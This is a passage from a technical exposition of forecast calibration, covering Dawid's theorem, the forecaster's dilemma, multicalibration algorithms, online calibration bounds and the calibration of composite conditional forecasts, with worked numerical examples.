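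Let sᵢ be 1 if the test includes day i and 0 if it does not. Dawid's theorem states that if the test includes infinitely many days, then the forecaster must believe with probability one that

Σ sᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) / Σ sᵢ → 0,

where the sums run over the days so far. In words, the average forecast on the selected days and the frequency of rain on them draw together. "Winter days with a forecast close to 30%" is an admissible selection, so a coherent forecaster who knows the season expects to be calibrated within seasons as well as overall.

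This holds because, given everything known the day before, the forecaster's expected value for Yᵢ − pᵢ is zero. Whether to include the day is already decided by then, so selecting days doesn't change this expectation. Under the forecaster's probabilities, the errors on the selected days are therefore uncorrelated, and the average of n of them has a variance of at most 1/(4n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Dawid's full proof uses a theorem about martingales, which are sums of this kind, to show that the average converges to zero with probability 1. This is a stronger result than the average being likely to be small when n is large.

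The argument fails if the selection depends on the outcome. If someone picked only the dry days, the frequency of rain on them would be zero whatever the forecasts had been.

Admissible selections can expose a weakness that an ordinary calibration check misses. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster assumes that days are independent and forecasts roughly the past frequency of rain. If it rains on 30% of days in the long run, the forecasts settle near 30% and are calibrated overall. But suppose it rains on 51% of days that follow a rainy day and on 21% of days that follow a dry one. If we selected only the days after rain, we would find that it rained on 51% of them, while the forecasts were about 30%.

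The theorem describes what the forecaster believes, which may turn out to be false. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person's beliefs are coherent but will soon prove wrong. Dawid found the result troubling because a coherent forecaster has to give probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, however strong the evidence of miscalibration becomes.

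The theorem is still useful for separating fair tests from unfair ones. Forecasters who fail a large admissible test cannot object to the choice of days, since their own probabilities implied that they would pass. They could reasonably object if they did not know the context when they made the forecast, for example if it was the result of a patient's genetic test that came back later. Failing such a test shows that the forecast left out useful information, not that the forecaster reasoned badly. The earlier examples of forecasters who were calibrated overall but not within contexts also left out useful information.

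### Judging forecasts only after extreme events

People often select by outcome without noticing, as when they look back after a financial crash or a flood to see who predicted it. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gave a 5% chance of a storm on 900 days, of which 45 had storms, and a 50% chance on 100 days, of which 50 had storms. An alarmist gave a 90% chance on all 1,000 days. The next table gives their Brier scores.

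| Days used for judging | Calibrated forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 days | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Only the 95 days with storms | 0.559 | 0.010 |

It stormed on exactly 5% of the days when the calibrated forecaster said 5%, and on exactly 50% of the days when the forecaster said 50%. The average forecast on the days with storms was only 29%, which looks like a serious underestimate, but only someone who knew the outcomes could be calibrated on those days alone.

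*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its name. In its simulation, the outcome was a number scattered around a mean that changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the mean and reported it. Another, the "extremist", added 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the informed forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the informed forecaster.

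The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the mean a strong predictor of the outcome, the informed forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases. The risk of a reversal is therefore greatest for events such as earthquakes and financial crises, where the best available forecast is usually a low probability.

Judging forecasts only after extreme outcomes also encourages exaggeration. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, which prompts people to ask whether anyone predicted the demand well. A forecaster who expects questions only on such days has a reason to overstate the chance of extreme demand, because nobody checks the forecast if that demand doesn't occur.

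The simplest remedy is to select cases by their forecast. In the storm example, anyone interested in dangerous days can examine the 100 days with a forecast of 50%, which could be identified in advance. Lerch and colleagues also recommend scores that give extra weight to extreme values while still counting every case. One such score uses only the forecast probabilities of exceeding high thresholds, but it penalises false alarms on quiet days as well as missed extremes. In the simulation, it restored the correct ranking, with the informed forecaster at 0.018 and the extremist at 0.575.

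An analyst can fairly check forecasts against only extreme outcomes if the forecasts are restricted to the same range. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) describes a method for doing this with forecasts of whole distributions. Suppose a forecaster always gives a 10% chance that the wind will exceed 20 metres per second and a 2% chance that it will exceed 25. These forecasts imply that the wind should also exceed 25 on one fifth of the days when it exceeds 20, and an analyst can check that fraction using only those days. But forecasts of 1% and 0.2% would imply the same fraction, so this method cannot show whether strong winds were more common than forecast. It also cannot test forecasts of a yes-or-no event, because every selected case is a yes.

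### When new contexts keep appearing

In a fixed record, calibration in every context guarantees calibration overall. This may not hold if the forecaster keeps meeting new contexts, such as new diseases or new kinds of question. The forecasts in each context can then become calibrated in the long run without the whole record ever becoming calibrated.

Suppose the forecaster always says 50%, and the cases arrive in blocks. In block m, a new context opens with 2^m cases, and the event happens in all of them. Each older context also gets one more case. Within each context, the event alternates between not happening and happening in these added cases, so the forecasts for them are well calibrated.

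| Blocks completed | Frequency in context 1 | Frequency in context 5 | Frequency in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 100% | 92% |
| 10 | 55% | 92% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 52% | 83% | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 52% | Over 99.99% |

Each context has finitely many bad forecasts followed by infinitely many good ones, so its frequency approaches 50%. But after M blocks, there are 2^(M+1) − 2 bad forecasts across all contexts and only M(M − 1)/2 good ones, so the overall frequency approaches 100% and the overall error approaches 50 points.

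At every stage, the overall error is still the average of the errors within contexts, weighted by each context's share of the cases. About half of the cases always belong to the newest context, where every forecast has been wrong so far, while the share belonging to any particular old context shrinks towards zero. Checking the limit in each context separately therefore measures that context's error only once it has almost no effect on the overall error.

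A forecaster who is calibrated in every context is also calibrated overall if the number of contexts is fixed and finite, because the overall error cannot exceed the largest error in any one context. The same is true with infinitely many contexts if each one's share of the cases approaches a limit and those limits add up to 1. A finite number of contexts then covers nearly all the cases, and the rest can add only a little error.

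The example is also consistent with Dawid's theorem. The whole record is an admissible selection, so a coherent forecaster would expect to be calibrated on it too. In practice, an analyst can remedy this by adding a context for novelty, which separates the cases in each context's opening block from all later cases. The event will have happened in 100% of the opening cases, which makes the problem obvious from the start.

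### Errors that pooled figures concealed

Psychologists describe a hard–easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose someone answers 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones, is 70% confident in every answer, and gets 55 of the hard ones and 85 of the easy ones right. Overall, they are right on 140 of 200, or 70%, the same as their stated confidence.

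Such results depend on how researchers decide which questions are hard. If they use the share of people who answered correctly, they are sorting by outcome, and answers that happened to be wrong will end up in the hard group even if everyone is well calibrated. Measuring difficulty with a different group of people removes that element of luck, but it still sorts the questions by how misleading they were, which the people answering may not have known.

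Weather services often check pooled calibration with a chart called a rank histogram. They run a set of simulations, called an ensemble, and record where the observed value ranks among the simulated ones. If the ensemble is reliable, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that unreliable ensembles can also produce a flat histogram. The invented figures below show how this can happen with an ensemble of two temperature simulations.

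| Type of day | Observed value below both | Between them | Above both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations too warm | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Simulations too cold | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Simulations too far apart | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| All days | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The forecasts are unreliable on each of the three types of day, but the pooled counts are perfectly even. Hamill also warns that a statistical test of flatness needs observations far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) shows that correlation over time, or between the members of an ensemble, also affects the histogram. It uses temperature and wind forecasts for 90 stations across the United States to illustrate a way to filter out the correlation.

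*Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (Qi, Yu and Greiner, 2024) gives a medical example with six patients. Each patient's actual survival time has a predicted probability, and two of the six probabilities fall in each third of the range, as they should. But both probabilities in the middle third belong to one group of patients, and both in the top third belong to the other.

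Real weather forecasts provide a large-scale example, though for average temperature rather than probabilities. Shah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vernier*, compared forecasts from a US government model with station readings from January to September 2026. Although the forecasts were too cold by only 0.06 °C on average across all stations, a separate correction for each station and time of day, fitted to earlier years, reduced the average size of the error from 1.67 to 1.43 °C.

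The same correction increased the pooled bias to 0.20 °C, so anyone looking only at that figure would have concluded that the forecasts had become worse. Each correction was a fitted line, not just a constant shift, so some of the gain may have come from rescaling the forecasts rather than from removing opposite errors at different stations and times.

Average accuracy can mislead in the same way. Friedli, Ginsbourger and Bhend (2019), in *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions*, found that a statistical correction improved the accuracy of one-day rain forecasts at Swiss stations by 4.5% on average, but often made them worse in summer and early autumn.

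Le's study of prediction markets has the most detailed figures for probabilities. It covers 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Each contract pays $1 if an event happens, so people often read a price of 75 cents as a probability of 75%. Le estimated that events priced at 75 cents on Kalshi happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather.

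Le summarises each group of trades by a slope. If prices have no general bias towards yes or no, the slope is 1 when they are calibrated, above 1 when they are too close to 50% and below 1 when they are too extreme. For political trades made one to three hours before closing, the slope was 0.93, which seems close to ideal. But it was 1.81 for contracts on the Electoral College and −0.14 for contracts on the Biden administration, where events happened less often as the price rose. Contracts on the Trump administration, which made up 63% of the trades, had a slope of 1.08.

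A pooled slope needs more caution than a pooled frequency. A pooled frequency always lies between the lowest and highest group frequencies, but a slope fitted to all the trades can lie outside the range of the groups' slopes because it is not a weighted average of them. The slopes also depend on whether each trade or each contract counts as a case. In politics, they were on average 0.33 higher when a trade for 1,000 contracts counted 1,000 times rather than once.

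Le compared 216 cells, one for each combination of subject, time to closing and size of trade. After allowing for correlated trades, Le attributed roughly half of the variation in slope between cells to estimation noise. The tendency of political prices to stay too close to 50% remained after this adjustment. It also appeared on Polymarket, where the average political slope was 1.45. A pattern found on two exchanges is less likely to be a false alarm than one found on a single exchange with a small margin of error.

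Time to closing could be a misleading context. If an exchange closes a contract early because the event has happened, traders do not know the remaining time when they trade, and sorting by it partly sorts by the outcome. An analyst can avoid this by using the scheduled closing time announced before the trade.

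## How to produce forecasts that are calibrated in every context

A hospital can correct forecasts like those in the readmission table by adjusting them separately for each age group. In the 20–40% bin, the average forecast was 30%, but 25% of patients under 65 and 40% of older patients were readmitted. If the hospital instead forecasts 25% for future patients under 65 in this bin and 40% for older ones, and the readmission rates stay the same, the new forecasts will be calibrated in both age groups and therefore overall.

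### A separate forecaster for each context

The hospital treats each context as a separate forecasting problem, with its own table of corrections. Using a separate model for each context would serve the same purpose. Either way, the forecaster must know the context before giving the forecast.

Each context also needs enough past cases. Estimating a frequency near 30% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 525 cases, so ten contexts with four forecast levels each would take about 21,000. A forecaster with less data can use fewer levels. With only one level per context, every case gets that context's past frequency, as in the earlier seasonal forecasts of 55% and 30%. This requires the least data but makes the forecasts less accurate.

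Corrections also reflect chance variation in the old record, so the hospital should check the new forecasts on patients whose results it did not use to make them.

Correcting forecasts separately for each group fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list, as Okoroafor (2026) points out in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*. A 70-year-old with diabetes would get one forecast from the corrections for older patients and another from the corrections for diabetics. Sorting patients by every combination of attributes removes the conflict but may leave many combinations with hardly any patients.

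### Correcting one error at a time

Multicalibration keeps the overlapping groups but gives each case a single forecast, and it requires these forecasts to be calibrated on every group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to protect people whom a learning algorithm neglects. They describe a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. Those forecasts can be calibrated for the community as a whole, but they are too low for its creditworthy members. Multicalibration protects those members if a simple rule, such as a combination of four attributes, can identify them, because it requires calibration on every group that such a rule can pick out.

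The same paper gives an algorithm that finds errors and corrects them one after another. Roth, in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook, sets out a version with these steps:

1. Round every forecast to a grid, such as the multiples of 10%.
2. For each group and forecast level, let d be the difference between the forecast and the frequency of the event, and let m be the share of all cases that are in that group at that level.
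3. Find the group and level with the largest m × d², and change those forecasts to the observed frequency, rounded to the grid.
4. Repeat until the values of m × d² within each group add up to no more than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose a hospital forecast a 30% risk of complications for each of 1,000 patients, and the groups to check are all patients, patients over 65 and diabetics.

| Patients | Number | Complications | Frequency |
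|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, not diabetic | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Diabetic, 65 or under | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Over 65 and diabetic | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Neither | 400 | 120 | 30% |

The forecasts start out calibrated for everyone (300 complications in 1,000 patients) and for diabetics (90 in 300). But 160 of the 400 patients over 65 (40%) had complications, so the first round raises their forecasts from 30% to 40%. Here m is 0.4 and d is 0.10, so m × d² is 0.004.

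This correction makes the forecasts for diabetics miscalibrated, because their errors had cancelled only while they all had the same forecast. The 100 diabetics over 65 now have a forecast of 40% and a frequency of 70%, so m × d² is 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. The other 200 have a forecast of 30% and a frequency of 10%, which gives 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. The second round corrects the larger of these errors by raising the forecast for diabetics over 65 to 70%. The procedure finishes after two more rounds.

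| Round | Forecasts changed | Share of patients | Change | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.210 |
| 1 | Over 65 at 30% | 40% | 30% to 40% | 0.206 |
| 2 | Diabetic at 40% | 10% | 40% to 70% | 0.197 |
| 3 | Diabetic at 30% | 20% | 30% to 10% | 0.189 |
| 4 | Over 65 at 40% | 30% | 40% to 30% | 0.186 |

The fourth round returns the forecast for non-diabetic patients over 65 to 30%, where it began. Since correcting the forecasts for one group can make those for another miscalibrated, it is not obvious that the process ever ends.

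The corrections must eventually end because each one lowers the Brier score. Suppose a group of cases all have the forecast v, and the event happens in a fraction q of them. Their average squared error is (v − q)² + q(1 − q). Changing the forecast to q removes the first term, which is d², the square of the gap between v and q. If the group is a share m of all the cases, the overall score falls by exactly m × d². The score can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of corrections above any given size can be made.

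Rounding to the grid makes each gain slightly smaller but keeps the number of forecast levels fixed. Without it, corrections could keep creating new levels, each with fewer cases, which would slow progress. Roth proves that when the tolerance and grid spacing are both α, every round lowers the Brier score by at least α²/4, so the process stops within 4/α² rounds. For a tolerance of 0.01, that is at most 40,000 rounds.

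The falling score also means that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that any set of forecasts can be turned into multicalibrated ones that are at least as accurate.

### Why the whole population should be one of the groups

If the hospital had left "everyone" off the list, the algorithm would never have checked the forecast for the 400 patients who were neither diabetic nor over 65. That forecast of 30% happened to be right, but it would have stayed at 30% however often these patients had complications.

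In the earlier example, all 60 cases had a 50% forecast, which was calibrated on the overlapping groups A and B but not overall. An algorithm that checked only A and B would make no corrections. If it also checks all 60 cases together, it first lowers every forecast to about 42%. The forecasts are then too low on average in both A and B, and after four more corrections each forecast matches the frequency in its part of the record: 25% in A only, 25% in B only and 75% in both.

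### How much data multicalibration needs

The algorithm bases each correction on the results of earlier ones, usually on the same data, so it can fit chance patterns in that data. Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors controlled this risk with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much a calculation can depend on any one person's data.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) calculates how many cases are needed in the worst case. For a fixed number of groups, halving the error takes about four times as many cases, the same as for overall calibration. If the number of groups grows, even slowly, as the target error shrinks, halving the error takes about eight times as many. According to the paper, the original algorithm's guarantee required about 128 times as many cases to halve the error.

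Okoroafor reduces this to eight times with an algorithm that can handle families of groups too large to list. It does so by calling a standard learning routine that searches the family for the group that best fits a given pattern. The paper also shows that, for some families, producing multicalibrated forecasts is computationally easier than auditing someone else's forecasts to measure how far they are from being multicalibrated.

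Setting data aside to correct a model after training leaves less data for training it. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which, on some benchmark tasks and families of groups, models trained with methods for ordinary calibration were better multicalibrated than models corrected with held-back data.

### Forecasting one case at a time

These methods learn from past cases and assume that future ones will resemble them. A forecaster who meets cases one at a time may not be able to assume this, so theorists study a game with T rounds. In each round, the forecaster gives a probability while an adversary decides whether the event happens. The adversary knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not the current forecast.

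The forecaster has to choose forecasts partly at random. An adversary who could predict the forecasts would make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts would be miscalibrated at every forecast level.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run whatever the outcomes are. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, call the result surprising, and it is, because the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the weather.

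We can measure how quickly this happens by adding up the absolute differences, at each forecast level, between the number of events and the number the forecasts implied. For example, if it rained on 34 of 100 days with a forecast of 30%, that level contributes 4. Foster and Vohra's bound on this total grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of forecasts. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is 100 after 1,000 forecasts and 10,000 after a million, so the bound on the error per forecast falls from 10 percentage points to 1.

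*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* explains the exponent with an argument due to Sergiu Hart. Suppose the forecaster learns the true chance of rain before each of T rounds and rounds it to one of m levels. Rounding adds at most T/m to the total error. Random variation adds further error, because each level gets about T/m forecasts and its number of rainy days typically differs from the expected number by about √(T/m), for a total of √(mT) over all m levels. Using more levels reduces the rounding error but increases the error from random variation, and the two balance at about T^(2/3) when m is T^(1/3). With a million forecasts, the forecaster would use 100 levels, and each source would add about 10,000 to the total error. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a forecaster who randomises can do as well without learning the true chances.

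The best known exponent was 2/3 until 2025, when Dagan and colleagues proved that a slightly smaller one is possible. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit figure, about 0.66294. For a million forecasts, the resulting bound is only 5% lower than T^(2/3), again ignoring constants. Their proof shows that a suitable method exists but doesn't give a fast way to compute it. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) describes an efficient method whose exponent is also below 2/3. The best possible exponent is still unknown, but no method can get it below 0.54389.

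These small gains come from not always reporting the true chance. Suppose it has rained on too many of the days with a 30% forecast. A forecaster who knows that today's chance is 29% can say 30% anyway, and on average the surplus of rainy days will shrink. The new error offsets part of the earlier one, so a check of overall calibration alone won't detect it.

### Passing many checks at once

Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, considered an inspector who checks forecasts with a list of rules. Each rule uses what has happened so far to decide which days to test, such as odd-numbered days or days after rain. Lehrer proved that a forecaster who knows the list can pass every test on it, whatever the weather. The list can be infinite, as long as its rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

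Lehrer's forecaster keeps a running error for each rule and chooses each forecast so that, whatever happens next, the new errors taken together do not add to the accumulated ones. Dawid had shown that coherent forecasters must expect to pass such tests. Lehrer's forecaster is certain to pass them without any beliefs about the weather, so passing is not evidence of expertise.

Lehrer's tests compare only the average forecast with the frequency of the event on the selected days. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, made this comparison separately in each forecast bin, which amounts to testing calibration within each context. They too constructed a method that passes these tests in the long run for every possible sequence of outcomes.

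### When the context depends on the forecast

Sandroni and his co-authors also considered what they called forecast-based checking rules, which use the forecast itself to select days. One such rule might select days when a forecaster's probability of rain was at least 10 percentage points above the national weather service's. Nobody can tell whether a day belongs to this context until the forecast is made. The forecast need not affect the weather or anything else; it only determines whether the day is selected.

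*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* shows that these forecast-dependent contexts make calibration harder to achieve. If there are instead a fixed number of contexts that the forecaster knows before forecasting, the forecaster can run a separate copy of a good method in each one, just as the hospital could for each age group. If T forecasts divide equally among K contexts and each copy has an error of (T/K)^(2/3), the errors add up to K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Eight contexts double the total, but the exponent of T stays the same. A method with a smaller exponent would keep it too. The exponent also stays the same with a fixed number of overlapping groups if each combination of memberships has its own copy.

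When contexts depend on the forecast, the forecaster would have to choose a copy before forecasting, but the right copy depends on the forecast. The paper proves that no other method avoids this difficulty, using three non-overlapping contexts that sort the forecasts into too high, too low and about right. For any forecasting method, the expected error in at least one of these contexts grows at least in proportion to T^(2/3). The best bound for overall calibration grows more slowly, so calibration in these three contexts is strictly harder. Existing methods already match the T^(2/3) rate up to logarithmic factors.

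The proof gives the forecaster every apparent advantage. The true chance of rain cycles through about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values between 25% and 75%, and the forecaster learns it before each round. For a million rounds, we could use the 51 whole percentages in that range and count a forecast as about right if it is within half a point of the true chance. The forecaster then has two options:

- **Stray from the true chance.** Every forecast in the "too high" context exceeds the true chance by at least half a point, so on average the errors there build up instead of cancelling. The same happens in the other direction in the "too low" context. Straying on all million rounds produces an expected error of at least 5,000 across the two contexts, so at least 2,500 in one of them.
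- **Stay close to the true chance.** Each of the 51 values comes up about 19,600 times, and luck alone makes the number of rainy days differ from the expected number by about 50 on average. A surplus at one value can't offset a shortfall at another, because a forecast of 30.2% is "about right" only when the true chance is 30%. The differences add up to about 2,700.

A forecaster could mix the two, for example by straying from the true chance only after bad luck. The paper shows that this reduces the error by at most a constant factor. If the forecaster strays often, the errors in the first two contexts are large. Otherwise, enough forecasts remain in the third for chance errors to accumulate. Saying 30% when the chance is 29% helps with overall calibration, but it fails here because it puts the day in the "too high" context.

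Calibration in every context still gives calibration overall. The three contexts cover every round without overlapping, so the overall error is at most the sum of the errors in the three. The lower bound limits only how quickly a forecaster can become calibrated within contexts. Even at the slower rate, the error per forecast is proportional to T^(−1/3), which approaches zero as T grows, so a forecaster can still become calibrated in all three contexts.

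The paper finds the same T^(2/3) limit, up to logarithmic factors, for groups that the forecaster knows in advance, if the number of groups grows roughly as the cube of the logarithm of T. The best possible rate is still unknown when the number grows more slowly.

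## When the context is unknown and must itself be forecast

A hospital knows a patient's age before it gives a forecast, but in many other settings the forecaster does not yet know the context. A bill's chance of becoming law depends on whether the legislature holds a final vote on it, but an analyst forecasting months ahead does not know whether that vote will happen.

The analyst can forecast each part separately and combine the results. Let r_z be the forecast probability that context z occurs. Let q_z be the conditional forecast, meaning the probability of the event on the supposition that z occurs. The composite forecast is

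c = Σ r_z × q_z,

where the sum runs over the contexts. An analyst who gives a bill a 60% chance of a vote, and a 70% chance of passing if there is one, has a composite forecast of 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, because a bill can't pass without a vote.

Two forecasts that are each calibrated on their own can combine into a composite that is not. The composite's formula resembles the law of total expectation, but it multiplies forecasts of frequencies instead of the actual frequencies, so the law does not guarantee that the composite is calibrated.

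### Which conditional forecasts can be checked

The forecasting site Metaculus (2023) asks for conditional forecasts in pairs. One pair concerned whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community's forecast was 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024, and 44% if it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true. If Bing did not reach that share and Alphabet's value fell below $1 trillion, the site would score the 44% like any other forecast of an event that happened, and would not score the 56%.

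Choosing cases by something that happened after the forecast is usually unfair, as it was with forecasts judged only on stormy days. It is fair for conditional forecasts because they apply only if the condition is met. Someone who forecasts a 56% chance if Bing reaches 5% makes no claim about the chance if it doesn't.

Suppose that every q_z is calibrated on the cases where z occurred, and let q_Z be the conditional forecast for the context that actually occurred. The guarantee from earlier sections means that q_Z is calibrated over all the cases together. But nobody can announce q_Z in advance, because that would require knowing the context. If Bing had a 10% chance of reaching 5%, the composite for Alphabet would be 0.1 × 56% + 0.9 × 44% = 45.2%, which the guarantee does not cover because q_Z would be either 56% or 44%.

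### Calibrated parts with a miscalibrated composite

Suppose two analysts cover 1,000 bills in a legislature. One forecasts whether each bill will get a vote, and says 20% for half of them and 80% for the rest. The other forecasts whether each bill would pass if it got a vote, and always says 50%.

| Forecast of a vote | Forecast of passing if there is a vote | Bills | Votes held | Bills passed | Composite | Share passed |
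|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 500 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 500 | 400 | 240 | 40% | 48% |

Both analysts are calibrated. The legislature voted on 20% of the bills in the first row and 80% of those in the second, and 250 of the 500 bills that got a vote passed. But the composite forecasts of 10% and 40% came true 2% and 48% of the time. The second analyst could have used the first analyst's forecasts to predict support, because bills with little chance of a vote also have less support when they get one. Of the bills that got a vote, only 10% of those in the first row passed, compared with 60% of those in the second.

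The original guarantee still holds for q_Z. For the 500 bills that got no vote, q_Z was 0%, and none became law. For the 500 that got a vote, it was 50%, and half became law.

These composites were too close to the average of 25%, but composites can also be too extreme. If 90 of the 100 votes in the first row had succeeded and 160 of the 400 in the second, half of all votes would still have succeeded. The composites of 10% and 40% would then have come true 18% and 32% of the time.

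Now suppose that in a southern legislature the first analyst says 50% for every bill, while the second says 20% for half the bills and 80% for the rest.

| Forecast of a vote | Forecast of passing if there is a vote | Bills | Votes held | Bills passed | Composite | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 500 | 100 | 20 | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 80% | 500 | 400 | 320 | 40% | 64% |

Both analysts are calibrated again. The legislature voted on half the bills, as the first analyst forecast, and votes succeeded 20% of the time when the second analyst forecast 20% and 80% of the time when the forecast was 80%. But the composite forecasts average 25%, while 34% of the bills became law, so they lack even average balance. This time the first analyst ignored the information in the second analyst's forecasts, which would have helped predict which bills got a vote because leaders held votes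 more often on bills that were likely to pass. The arithmetic is the same whether the leaders read the forecasts or counted their supporters.

### Where the error comes from

For two contexts, let Z be 1 if there is a vote and 0 if not, and let r be the forecast probability of a vote. Then in every case

Y − c = (Y − q_Z) + (Z − r) × (q₁ − q₀).

The first term is the error of the conditional forecast for the context that occurred. The second is the error of the context forecast, multiplied by how much the conditional forecasts differ between contexts. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, an error in r has no effect.

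A bill can't pass without a vote, so q₀ is zero in both legislatures. In the north, q₁ is always 50%, so the second term is half the vote forecast's error, and that error averages zero. The first term also averages zero because the passage forecasts are calibrated. The average composite is therefore correct even though both composite values are wrong.

Votes in the south were 30 points less common than forecast when q₁ was 20%, and 30 points more common when it was 80%. The second term averages −0.3 × 0.2, or −6 points, for the first half of the bills and 0.3 × 0.8, or +24 points, for the second half. Its average over all the bills is +9 points, which is the gap between 25% and 34%.

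### A condition that makes the composite calibrated

Both failures would disappear if each analyst took full account of the other's forecasts. Let F be the complete list of component forecasts in a case, meaning every r_z and every q_z. The composite is calibrated if, for every context z with a positive r_z,

P(Z = z | F) = r_z and E[Y | F, Z = z] = q_z.

In words, among cases with the same complete list of forecasts, each context must occur as often as forecast, and the event must happen as often as forecast within each context. To prove this, we apply the law of total expectation to the cases that share a list:

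E[Y | F] = Σ P(Z = z | F) × E[Y | F, Z = z] = Σ r_z × q_z = c.

Cases with the same composite can have different lists, but the frequency of the event is c for each of those lists, so it is also c for all of them together.

The northern analysts meet only the first requirement, and the southern analysts meet only the second. If the northern passage forecasts had been 10% and 60%, the composites would have been 2% and 48%. If the southern vote forecasts had been 20% and 80%, the composites would have been 4% and 64%. In both cases, the composites would have matched the outcomes.

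A forecaster meets both requirements by basing every component on the same information and reporting the true probabilities conditional on it. The risk of failing them is greatest when different people or models supply the components, or when one person considers each one separately.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because errors can offset each other. Suppose an analyst gives every bill a 50% chance of getting a vote and a 40% chance of passing if it gets one, which makes the composite forecast a 20% chance of becoming law. If the legislature votes on 40% of the bills and passes half of those, 20% become law. The composite is right although both parts are wrong, but it would become wrong if only one of the two actual rates changed.

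### What the rules of probability can guarantee

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, derives the usual formula for conditional probability from calibration. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events in the set, which is average balance on that set. The main derivation assumes that all cases receive the same predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 bills a 50% chance of a vote and a 20% chance of becoming law, and that 500 get a vote and 200 become law. The only calibrated forecast for becoming law given a vote is then 200/500, or 40%, which is 20% divided by 50%.

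The same calculation in reverse gives the composite, 50% × 40% = 20%. It works because each forecast is the same for every bill. Höltgen concludes that the rules of probability generate calibrated predictions "on certain sets" from calibrated predictions on related sets. The northern bills show why that qualification matters. The 50% passage forecast was calibrated on all the votes together, but not on the 100 votes for bills in the first row, so multiplying it by 20% gave a composite that was wrong for those bills.

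Höltgen also notes that if several methods are each calibrated on their own set of events, their predictions are calibrated on all those events combined. The result does not extend to averaging several predictions of the same event.

### Averages of calibrated forecasts

In the earlier example of two forecasters who each said 25% or 75%, both were calibrated but their average was not. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that a weighted average of calibrated forecasters is always uncalibrated if the weights are fixed and positive and the forecasters sometimes disagree.

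For yes-or-no events, there is a short proof. Let p₁ and p₂ be calibrated forecasts, and let a = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂ be their weighted average. Any calibrated forecast p satisfies E[pY] = E[p²], because Y averages p among the cases with forecast p. Applying this to p₁ and p₂ gives

E[aY] − E[a²] = w(1 − w) × E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

If a were calibrated, the left side would be zero. The right side is positive unless the forecasters always agree. When it is positive, the averages are, on the whole, too close to the overall frequency of the event. In the example, the event happened 0% of the time when the average was 25% and 100% of the time when it was 75%. For forecasts that are whole distributions, Gneiting and Ranjan prove that the average is too spread out.

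This result need not apply to a composite, because its weights vary from case to case and each conditional forecast applies only in its own context. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a condition that covers any method of combining forecasts. If the frequency of the event given all the component forecasts depends only on the combined forecast, then the combined forecast is calibrated exactly when it equals that frequency. The joint condition above ensures calibration because it makes E[Y | F] equal to c.

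Gneiting and Ranjan treat the frequency given all the component forecasts as the realistic target for anyone combining them. Using all the information behind the forecasts would be better, but experts often can't share it or even identify it.

Forecasts are still worth averaging even when the average is not calibrated. The term w(1 − w) × E[(p₁ − p₂)²] is also the amount by which the average's Brier score is lower than the weighted average of the two forecasters' scores. In the example, each forecaster scores 0.188 and their average scores 0.156. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than 50 years of research in *Forecast combinations* and consider it well established that combining forecasts improves accuracy on average.

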